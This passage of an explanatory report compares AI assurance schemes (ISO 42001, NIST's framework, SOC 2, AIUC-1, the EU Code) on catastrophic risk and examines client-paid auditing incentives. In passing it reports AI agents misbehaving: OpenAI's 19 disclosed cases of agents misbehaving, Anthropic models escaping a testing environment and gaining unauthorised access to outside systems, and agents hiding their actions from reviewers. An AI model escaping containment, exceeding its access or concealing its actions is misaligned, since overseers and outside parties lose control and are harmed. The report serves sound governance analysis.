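| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assessment of effects on people and societies | Weapons help, as a foreseeable misuse |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Specifications, tests, release, monitoring and logs | Release tests; theft of models, in the guidance |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Sources, quality and preparation of data | Hazardous training data, if the company screens for it |
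| A.8 Information | 4 | Documents for users, incident plans, reports of harm | Outsiders can report harm |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Rules for responsible and intended use | Human oversight, in the guidance |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities | None directly |

No control requires an auditor to ask about weapons, loss of control or stolen weights by name. Theft comes closest to being covered, because Annex B, which gives guidance on carrying out the controls, says companies should identify threats such as "model stealing". But the standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for guidance, and Annex B says companies don't have to justify leaving its guidance out. An auditor can ask how Larkspur protects its weights, but can't require protection that would stop a foreign intelligence service. The standard recommends combining it with ISO 27001, which covers information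 security in much more depth, but Larkspur would choose what that certificate covers too.

For loss of control, the guidance recommends human reviewers who can override a system's decisions, and it lists "controllability" among the things developers should consider. Its examples of systems that can harm people are mostly ones that grant loans, diagnose illnesses or drive cars. A reviewer who can reverse decisions is a sensible safeguard for a bank's loan system, but offers little protection against an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) that hides what it is doing. The control on logging requires a company to keep logs at least while the system is "in use", and lets the company decide whether to keep them during training.

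The control on deployment is probably the one that could do the most to reduce catastrophic risk. It requires a company to make sure that its systems meet "appropriate requirements" before it deploys them. If Larkspur's requirements include an acceptable virus evaluation score for the same version of the model that it releases, an auditor can pick several releases and compare their test and release records. This check could have caught the team in the earlier example that tested one version and released another. The lab has to write the requirement itself, but an outside auditor then checks whether the lab met it.

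The channel for concerns is useful for a similar reason. An engineer who thinks Larkspur has underestimated a risk can use it whatever the statement of applicability contains. The guidance recommends letting staff report anonymously, protecting them from reprisals and giving the people who handle reports the power to investigate.

### The audit and the checks on the auditor

Larkspur must audit its own management system and have its managers review the results before it calls in a certifier. The certifier's first audit has two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In stage one, the auditors read the main documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and judge whether Larkspur is ready for stage two. In stage two, they interview staff and sample records to see whether Larkspur does what the documents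 describe. Larkspur must correct any major nonconformity, meaning a serious failure to meet a requirement, before it can be certified. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year to check that the company is maintaining the system.

IBM completed the certification process in under three months with no nonconformities, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had no findings in its first surveillance audit in November 2025, Patil writes in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. A clean result is evidence of a company's discipline, but companies write many of the requirements themselves, and undemanding ones are easier to meet.

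Accreditation bodies check certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. The standard covers certifiers' conflicts of interest, the technical competence of their auditors, the length of audits, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a new certification market needs specific criteria for the people who work in it. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as examples of the difficulties the standard deals with. An auditor could be competent in all four areas and still be unable to judge the quality of a virus evaluation.

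ISO had published ISO 42001 about 19 months earlier, in December 2023, according to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026). The American accreditation body ANAB gave its first accreditation for the standard to Schellman in September 2024. ISO/IEC 42006 didn't exist yet, so ANAB had to judge Schellman by older, more general rules. Anthropic and AWS both got their certificates in this period. Tesseract Academy thinks the assurance behind early certificates differs from that behind newer ones, but doesn't consider the early ones worthless.

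A buyer will have some trouble checking the chain. Nine months after BSI announced its accreditation for ISO 42001 by UKAS, the British accreditation body, Tesseract Academy searched the public UKAS register and found no mention of the standard. (BSI's announcement dates from November 2025, though CEPA puts the accreditation in January 2026.) An international database, IAF CertSearch, can alert users when a certifier suspends or withdraws a certificate they follow, but it doesn't let them list all the certificates from one certifier.

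Tesseract Academy, which checks suppliers' claims for a fee, recommends that buyers ask for the certificate number, the date the certifier gained accreditation for ISO 42001, and the statement of applicability. The bank would learn most about Larkspur from the statement of applicability, because the certificate doesn't show which of the 38 controls Larkspur left out.

There also seems to be no reliable count of how many companies hold the certificate. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* gives worldwide totals for 16 management system standards, such as 96,709 certificates for ISO 27001, but does not include ISO 42001.

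### What the companies' certificates cover

A company can choose to have its certificate cover its internal use of AI. The Danish company Auditdata (2026) holds one that covers its use of AI in software development, consulting and "internal organizational processes". The certificate lists the version of the statement of applicability it depends on and the deadline for the first surveillance audit, and it states that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products. Larkspur could have its researchers' use of unreleased models certified in the same way.

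The large AI companies mostly describe their certificates by the products they cover. AWS's certificate covers four services: Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Microsoft has certification for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a catalogue that includes OpenAI's models. The certifier, Mastermind, is accredited by the International Accreditation Service. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat are also certified (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). For OpenAI's models, Microsoft's certificate covers how Microsoft offers them to customers. OpenAI trained those models under its own management, which Microsoft's auditors had no obvious reason to examine.

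IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. The certificate probably covers training, since Granite is a family of models and not a service. Gauthier and Leist describe IBM's controls over more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. They also write that IBM tests Granite against real-world threats "beyond certification requirements", so by IBM's account the certificate didn't depend on those tests.

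The scope of Anthropic's certificate is less clear. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified "our AI management system". The announcement mentions policies on how Anthropic designs, develops and deploys AI, which suggests that the certificate covers development, but it doesn't state the scope and directs readers to the certificate on the company's Trust Center. An Anthropic help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API lists the certificate, and sends users of consumer products elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't state the scope either. These sources don't establish whether the auditors looked at unreleased models. The announcement also describes the certification as building on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, but that doesn't mean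 Schellman checked whether Anthropic follows the policy.

OpenAI may not have an ISO 42001 certificate. CEPA names it among the holders, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, doesn't include the standard. It lists eight enterprise products against SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a privacy standard. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* adds two cloud security standards, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) contain only a questionnaire that OpenAI filled in about itself. OpenAI may have a certificate that these pages omit, or CEPA may have meant Microsoft's certificate for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's row in the table below therefore describes its security and privacy assurance, while the other rows describe ISO 42001.

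| Company | Named products | Model training | Internal research use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial products, according to its help page | Suggested by the announcement | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Eight enterprise products | Not listed | Not listed |
| AWS | Four services | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | A model catalogue and several Copilot products | Not stated | Not stated |
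| IBM | Granite language models | Probably | Not stated |

An announcement can be vaguer than the certificate behind it, so "not stated" doesn't mean that the auditors left something out. But a customer who relies on these announcements has no basis for assuming that anyone checked how the company uses its models in research, where it may run its most capable models months before selling them.

### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

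By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, Fortune, October 2026). These cases offer a rough test of how much assurance covers when something goes wrong.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, which includes the months when most of the cases happened. But the accountant examined controls over security, availability, confidentiality and privacy only for particular products, including Codex, OpenAI's assistant for coding and other work. If a customer's copy of Codex misbehaved, the case involved a product in scope, though perhaps not a control that the accountant tested. OpenAI doesn't list research models among the products in scope, so the report doesn't cover a case in which one misbehaved during training.

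OpenAI's compliance pages don't link any of the 19 cases to a product in scope. No public source appears to report that an auditor or certification body reviewed, narrowed or suspended anything because of the cases, and the status page still listed all eight enterprise products on 28 July. Auditors normally keep their dealings with clients confidential, and an agent can misbehave without any failure of the controls they were hired to check, so this isn't evidence that the auditors failed.

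If an ISO 42001 certificate had covered the agents, OpenAI would have had an additional duty to respond, but only to a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. It would have had to deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check for similar failures elsewhere, and record all this. The certifier would ordinarily see those records at the next surveillance audit, which could be most of a year away, though ISO's rules for certifiers also allow special audits between the regular ones.

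It is less clear what would happen if an agent did something dangerous that no written rule covered. The standard counts "generally implied" expectations as requirements, so an auditor could argue that breaking out of a test environment is a nonconformity even if the lab had not forbidden it. But the lab would decide first whether it was a nonconformity, and the auditor might hear of the case only if the lab had recorded it.

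## The NIST framework and AIUC-1: how far catastrophic risk enters

ISO 42001 lets a lab decide how much attention its certified management system gives to the risk of AI helping with weapons. Some other documents that labs and their customers use name such dangers, but few require anyone to test for them.

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. Dhiman describes its four functions, which at Larkspur might look like this:

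- Govern: the board decides who is responsible for AI risks and who can stop a release.
- Map: staff work out who will use a new model, for what, and how someone might misuse it.
- Measure: the safety team picks tests for those risks, including the virus evaluation, and records the results.
- Manage: executives decide which risks to reduce first and whether to release the model.

No company can get a certificate for following NIST's framework. NIST doesn't run a certification scheme for it, and a certifier would need requirements that a company either meets or doesn't. The framework instead sets out results worth pursuing and lets each organisation choose how to pursue them. Larkspur could still pay an auditor to confirm a specific claim, such as that it lists expected misuses before every release, but "we follow NIST" is too vague to audit, as is "the model is safe".

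Frontier labs describe their work in NIST's terms. Google organised its February 2025 responsible AI report around the four functions of NIST's framework, and Microsoft had done the same in 2024. OpenAI also cites NIST, but it had to write its own rules for dangerous capabilities because the framework doesn't contain any. The framework recommends that an organisation stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until it can manage them, but it doesn't define those risks, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

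### Help with weapons on NIST's list

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, known as AI 600-1, with twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions. The profile doesn't rank the risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information comes first only because the list is alphabetical. "Confabulation", meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence, comes second. The other ten include data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias and intellectual property.

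Cyberattacks come under information security, which covers both attacks on AI systems and the help AI gives to attackers. Loss of control isn't one of the profile's twelve risks. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence and set aside more speculative risks from future systems. That was defensible in 2024, but the evidence has changed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, as CFO Dive reported.

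On weapons, the profile is more specific than ISO 42001. One suggested action is to write a test plan and a response policy before developing highly capable models, then check the models periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. Another is to set minimum thresholds for deciding whether to release a model. If Larkspur did both, it would have a small frontier safety framework, though it would still have to choose the thresholds itself. It would face no penalty for skipping both actions.

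NIST has since covered frontier risks in more depth in separate documents. In January 2025, its AI Safety Institute published a second draft of AI 800-1, guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and model theft. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CAISI has since published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and, in January 2026, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. According to Dhiman, NIST is also revising the 2023 framework. This work may improve the tests that labs run, but a lab can ignore it without losing a certificate.

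### What a SOC 2 report covers

The SOC 2 report that the bank wanted from Larkspur is an accountant's assessment of the controls over an organisation's information systems. The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, writes the criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). They fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. A "type 1" report contains the accountant's opinion on the design of the controls on one date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, such as the twelve months in OpenAI's latest report.

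None of the five categories deals with what a customer might do with a correct answer. Processing integrity, for example, covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation, in line with the company's own objectives. A model that gave accurate instructions for growing a virus wouldn't breach it unless the company had made refusing such requests one of those objectives. "Security" here means protecting the company's systems and its customers' data from intruders, so a model can be very secure in this sense and still help its users break into other people's systems.

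The AICPA has proposed changes to the criteria and is taking comments until mid-January 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Because the criteria are meant for information systems of every kind, they are unlikely to include a virus evaluation, so the AICPA's work with AIUC probably matters more for catastrophic risk.

### AIUC-1 and its two controls on severe misuse

Phil Venables, the former head of security at Google Cloud, called for "a SOC 2 for AI agents" in a statement on a website for AIUC-1. AIUC-1 is meant to be that standard. It has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The Cloud Security Alliance says the reliability domain includes testing an agent for hallucinations (made-up statements) and unauthorised tool use.

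AIUC-1 covers catastrophic risk in its "society" domain. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two controls in that domain. One requires a company to "implement or document" guardrails against the use of its AI for cyberattacks, and the other requires the same for catastrophic misuse. The AIUC-1 website also lists chemical, biological and nuclear risks in this domain.

AIUC-1 is some evidence that commercial demand doesn't always leave out severe risks. According to Schellman, more than 60 security leaders from large companies belong to the consortium behind the standard. It still covers dangers that a bank has no special reason to ask about. People from frontier labs may have influenced this. Schellman's announcement describes AIUC's founders as experts from Anthropic, and the website lists Anthropic's deputy security chief as a technical contributor.

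But "implement or document" could turn out to be a weak requirement, because many companies that sell agents build them on a model somebody else trained. Suppose a supplier of legal software builds its agent on Larkspur's model. The supplier could plausibly meet the control by describing the guardrails Larkspur put in the model, and its certificate would then depend partly on Larkspur's own account of its safeguards. If Larkspur then cited its customers' certificates as evidence that its model was safe, it would be relying partly on that same account.

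### What the technical tests can detect

The main difference between AIUC-1 and both ISO 42001 and SOC 2 is that AIUC-1 tests the product. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes quarterly red-teaming and an annual review of controls, whereas an ISO 42001 holder can go a year between audits. Frequent retesting makes sense because an agent's behavior can change as soon as its maker switches to a new model.

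KPMG received a certificate in August for aIQ Capture, an agent platform it developed, after more than 900 technical tests (KPMG, 2026). These covered, among other things, hallucinations, high-risk subjects, harmful content and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read).

Nine hundred tests is a lot for detecting ordinary errors. If an agent fails on a fraction *p* of prompts of some kind, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure.

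If a system passes all of 900 similar tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 300. If only 50 of those tests were about weapons, its failure rate on weapons tests could be as high as about 6%.

A business may accept a customer service agent that gets one answer in 300 wrong, but someone who wants help with a virus can keep trying. At that failure rate, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be higher, because attackers learn from their failures and look for prompts that the testers didn't think of. KPMG itself cautioned that the certificate doesn't eliminate risk, according to CFO Dive.

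The certificates have mostly gone to companies that sell AI applications. KPMG names Fin (customer service), Harvey (legal work), and Cursor and Lovable (programming) as other holders. Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for auditors, got its certificate in May after an audit by Schellman (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). The financial software company BlackLine announced its own in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). None of these companies is a frontier lab in the sense used here, although several probably depend on one.

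AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, while national accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers for ISO 42001. A buyer therefore has to trust AIUC to write good tests and to choose auditors who will apply them strictly.

### What the AICPA and AIUC are adding to SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). SOC 2 covers the controls around a company's systems, and AIUC-1 adds tests of how an AI agent behaves. The certification is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

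The AICPA and AIUC present their certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). That term describes a data leak or a wrong invoice better than an epidemic, because most of an epidemic's victims would have no connection with the business. However, if the certification includes all of AIUC-1, it will include the two controls on severe misuse. Companies already buy SOC 2 reports because their customers ask for them. If customers ask for this certification too, many suppliers could have to answer questions about weapons for the first time.

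An accountant can confirm that guardrails exist and that somebody tests them, but judging whether they would stop a determined attacker with some training in biology takes expertise that an accounting firm would probably have to bring in from outside.

### Five documents compared

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than any of these. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign up to it must evaluate their models for these risks, in many cases with outside evaluators, and write criteria for deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

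In the table, each of the five documents counts as naming a catastrophic risk only if it mentions help with weapons, severe cyberattacks carried out with AI, or loss of control. A general duty to consider harm to society doesn't count. Under tests, "yes" means that every company following the document must test for at least one of these risks, and "suggested" means that the document recommends such testing. A document counts as setting a threshold only if it specifies the level itself. "Not stated" means that the public descriptions by AIUC-1's auditors and partners don't give a clear answer.

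| Document | Names catastrophic risks | Requires a test for them | Sets a threshold | Reaches models used only inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | No | No | No, the lab writes its own criteria | Only if the lab includes them |
| NIST generative AI profile | Weapons and cyberattacks | Suggested | No, but suggests that the lab set one | Suggested |
| SOC 2 | No | No | No | Only if the lab includes them |
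| AIUC-1 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated | Only if the lab submits one |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Yes | No, the lab defines its own risk tiers | Mostly not |

None of the five documents clearly requires a lab to have a model tested if the lab uses it only for its own research. Companies that follow the EU Code must start assessing a model before they release it, and must protect its weights during that time. But the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so a model used only for research mostly falls outside them. The escapes that Anthropic disclosed happened in a testing environment, before any customer's certificate could have applied.

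NIST's profile and the EU Code cover catastrophic risk most fully, but neither leads to a certificate that a lab can show its customers. ISO 42001 and SOC 2 lead to a certificate or a report but don't mention catastrophic risk. AIUC-1 covers catastrophic risk and leads to a certificate, though so far the known certificate holders mostly sell applications. A lab that chose its assurance purely by what customers recognise would therefore end up with ISO 42001 and SOC 2.

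### What researchers find missing

*Crosswalks*, tables that match the clauses of one framework to those of another, can make these documents look more interchangeable than they are. Dhiman argues that the usual crosswalks between ISO 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act obscure real differences. The three differ in legal force, in how they define risk and in what they govern, which is an organisation for ISO 42001, a process for the NIST framework and a product for the AI Act. A lab that has filled in a crosswalk may believe that ISO 42001 certification covers NIST's twelve risks, although certification doesn't require the lab to look at any of them.

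*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. It concludes that existing standards, including ISO 42001, mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. Most of those standards date from before frontier models. The usual first step is to write down what a system is for and how people might misuse it, which is manageable for a program that scores loan applications but much harder for a model whose abilities depend on the prompt, the tools it can use and the software later connected to it. The paper also finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

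The paper sorts the open problems into three kinds: those where the science is unsettled, those where frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where organisations fail to do what everybody agrees they should. An auditor can catch problems of the third kind, such as Larkspur never having written its list of misuses. But if biologists disagree about which score on the virus evaluation means real danger, an auditor can't settle the question by checking Larkspur's records, and a standards committee that picked a number anyway would give a guess the authority of a standard.

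The paper also points out that standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Strangers' deaths count under Guide 51 regardless of the organisation's objectives, but under ISO 31000 they count to the extent that the organisation has made preventing them an objective. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI, while ISO 42001 uses a definition like the one in ISO 31000.

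### Were these standards ever meant for frontier risk?

A defender of ISO 42001 and SOC 2 could answer that thousands of ordinary organisations need a standard for the AI they deploy, and that a hospital using AI to schedule appointments would gain nothing from a virus evaluation. The defender could add that it is unfair to criticise these standards for not settling whether a frontier model is safe to release, because they were not written for that purpose. On this view, the few companies that train such models should have separate rules, like those the EU and several US states have written.

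This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the standards are badly written, but the standards are not only for deployers. Dhiman notes that ISO 42001 also applies to organisations that produce AI, and both Anthropic and IBM present their certificates as covering how they develop it. NIST's profile is also meant for all sorts of organisations, yet it includes weapons among its twelve risks. And a customer or an official could still misread Larkspur's certificate as evidence about its most dangerous models, even if the committee had hospitals in mind.

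Adding a small requirement needn't burden the hospital either. A sentence about severe misuse and loss of control, like ISO's existing one on climate change, would add one line to the hospital's records. It would also require Larkspur to write down an answer that its auditor could compare with its virus evaluation results.

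## How payment by the client affects what auditors report

In most assurance work, the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor. This arrangement, called client-pays, gives auditors a reason to be lenient with a client even if nobody asks them to. For example, an auditor who found that Larkspur's written answer on weapons didn't match its virus evaluation would have to report the mismatch while Larkspur was paying for the audit.

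### When a soft report pays

The standard account of this incentive comes from accounting research, in work by DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*. An auditor spends a lot on getting to know a new client, so the profit comes mostly from keeping the client for years. An honest but unwelcome report puts those years at risk. A soft report keeps the client happy, but if somebody exposes it, the auditor may lose other clients as well. A soft report therefore pays when

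*F* > *p* × *L*

where *F* is the future profit that an honest report would cost the auditor, *p* is the chance that somebody exposes a soft one, and *L* is the profit the auditor would lose after exposure.

In the made-up numbers below, an honest report always loses Larkspur's business, and exposure always loses every client, including Larkspur.

| | Small firm | Large firm | Large firm, severe risk |
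|---|---|---|---|
| Future profit from Larkspur (*F*) | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Future profit from all clients (*L*) | $3 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of exposure (*p*) | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| *p* × *L* | $0.6 million | $20 million | $1 million |
| Does a soft report pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

The small firm gains from a soft report unless the chance of exposure is above 67%. For the large firm, the threshold is 2%, which is why DeAngelo argued that bigger audit firms are more independent.

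The last column is the relevant one for catastrophic risk. False accounts tend to be discovered when the company runs out of money. But if an auditor accepts weak safeguards against misuse of a model, perhaps nobody will find out unless the misuse causes an epidemic. If the chance of discovery is 1%, even the large firm does better by going easy on Larkspur.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If exposure cost the large firm only 5% of its profit, a soft report would also be profitable at a 20% chance of exposure. If an honest report had only a one in four chance of losing Larkspur, *F* would fall to $0.5 million and the small firm would earn more by reporting honestly. But there are so few frontier labs that any firm specialising in them will probably get a large part of its income from each one.

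### Getting a clean report without a false one

A client that wants a clean report doesn't need a dishonest auditor. It can ask a narrower question, which is called scope shopping here.

Suppose an AI lab called Larkspur asks three firms to propose an audit of its model safety. The first proposes to examine the research cluster and the unreleased models, the second to examine only released models, and the third to check whether Larkspur ran the tests listed in its own policy. Larkspur hires the third firm, which finds that it ran them all. Every sentence in the firm's report is true, but the report leaves out the model's alarming scores on the virus tests because the firm was only checking whether the tests took place. Larkspur could get a similar result by choosing which version of the model to submit or which months the audit covers.

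Under DeAngelo's condition, an auditor has almost no reason to refuse a lab's request for a narrower audit. A narrower audit need not contain any false statement for others to expose, so the expected loss from exposure (*p* × *L*) is close to zero, and even a small fee (*F*) is enough reason to agree. For audit firms with a good reputation to protect, scope shopping is therefore probably a bigger worry than false reports.

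Shopping for a favourable auditor is also hard to prove. Labs have ordinary reasons to keep an audit narrow, such as cost and secrecy, and outsiders don't see the proposals a lab turned down. No public evidence shows a frontier lab choosing an auditor this way. However, Brundage and colleagues report that labs usually share non-public information with outside assessors under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of results. They recommend standard terms of engagement, partly to stop this shopping, and want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when problems turn up.

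### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment by the client affects what auditors report comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The state's High Court had introduced environmental audits in 1996. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its water and air, and sent the regulator a report. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per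 audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees ($800). Presumably, many auditors were not taking all the pollution samples.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
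- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900).
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

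Near the end, the engineers visited a sample of plants under the old rules so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. For suspended particulate matter (roughly, soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A made-up reading in that range lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

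The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some continued, since 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from attracting firms that were already more honest.

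About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, though the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because more honest reports changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, but it did so less than 10% of the time for plants only slightly over.

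Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this part helped on its own, but they didn't randomise its timing.

The 29% figure shouldn't carry over to AI, because Gujarat's auditors worked for less than the cost of the job, and a well-known firm auditing a frontier lab has more to lose by inventing data. Pollution also has a legal limit and a reading that somebody else can repeat. Parts of AI assurance are similar. An engineer could rerun Larkspur's virus evaluation on the same version of the model, or recheck a sample of staff permissions. But whether the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker is a matter of judgement, and two honest experts might disagree. Gujarat also had a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas the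 reader of a lab's SOC 2 report is usually a customer. Still, an AI assurance firm's reports could plausibly depend on who chooses it, pays it and checks its work, as the same audit firm's reports did in Gujarat within a single year.

### Bond ratings and the accountant's unconscious bias

Credit rating agencies are closer to AI auditors in that they give expert opinions about rare future events. They grade the risk that a borrower won't repay a bond. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

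Strobl and Xia, as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as DeAngelo's condition predicts.

The same pressure could be stronger in AI. Investors can eventually tell whether a rating agency is too generous because thousands of bonds either default or don't, but nobody will have a similar record for engineered epidemics. A rating agency can inflate a rating by moving it one step up a scale, but most AI audit reports don't have a scale. A generous AI auditor would more likely soften the wording or accept a narrower scope, which would be harder for a researcher to measure.

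Auditors can favour a client without calculating what they would gain. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms each judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside party. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the company's accounts followed the rules. The auditors had nothing to gain, since the company wasn't real and no fee depended on their answers. They seem to have favoured the company just because they imagined it as their client.

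These were cases on paper, without a reviewing partner or the threat of a lawsuit, so the effect in real audits could be smaller. It could also be larger, since real clients pay for years and get to know their auditors. The finding seems likely to apply to AI because this bias works through ambiguity, and deciding whether an engineered epidemic scores 1 or 2 for likelihood is more ambiguous than most accounting questions. Threats of punishment won't do much to reduce the bias, since an auditor who sincerely believes their own generous report isn't weighing the chance of exposure.

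### Accounting firms as the labs' business partners

The Big Four also make money by selling and installing the labs' products. In May 2024 PwC announced that it would be the biggest customer for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large companies, and its first reseller. In October 2025 Deloitte and Anthropic announced an alliance that would make Claude available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff and train 15,000 of them to help clients use it. KPMG said in 2023 that it would spend $2 billion over five years on an alliance with Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, and EY has also built AI services with Microsoft's technology.

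An alliance can be worth much more to an accounting firm than an audit fee. Suppose the large firm in the table also expects $50 million in profit from reselling Larkspur's models. It now has $52 million at stake with Larkspur and $150 million in total. At a 20% chance of exposure, a soft report has an expected cost of $30 million. That is less than the $52 million at stake with Larkspur, so a soft report is now profitable, although it wasn't before the alliance.

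The accountants' rules cover the plainest form of this conflict. The AICPA's code of conduct requires independence for attestation work such as SOC 2, and a material joint business arrangement with the client, including one to market or distribute the client's products, breaches that requirement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also bars financial auditors of US-listed companies from direct business relationships with those companies, apart from providing professional services and buying their products as an ordinary customer. A firm that resells Larkspur's chatbot on a large scale therefore can't also sign Larkspur's SOC 2 report, and the partnership may well be worth more to the firm than the audit work.

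These prohibitions cover the client, but it is less clear whether they cover the client's supplier. The maker of the legal software built on Larkspur's model could have its agent certified by the accounting firm that is Larkspur's reseller. A harsh finding about the model's guardrails against weapons help would then hurt the firm's business partner, though not its client. The code's general provisions on threats to independence might cover this, but the firm itself would be the first to judge whether they do. There is no public evidence that any of the Big Four has softened a report for this reason.

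### The allegations against Delve

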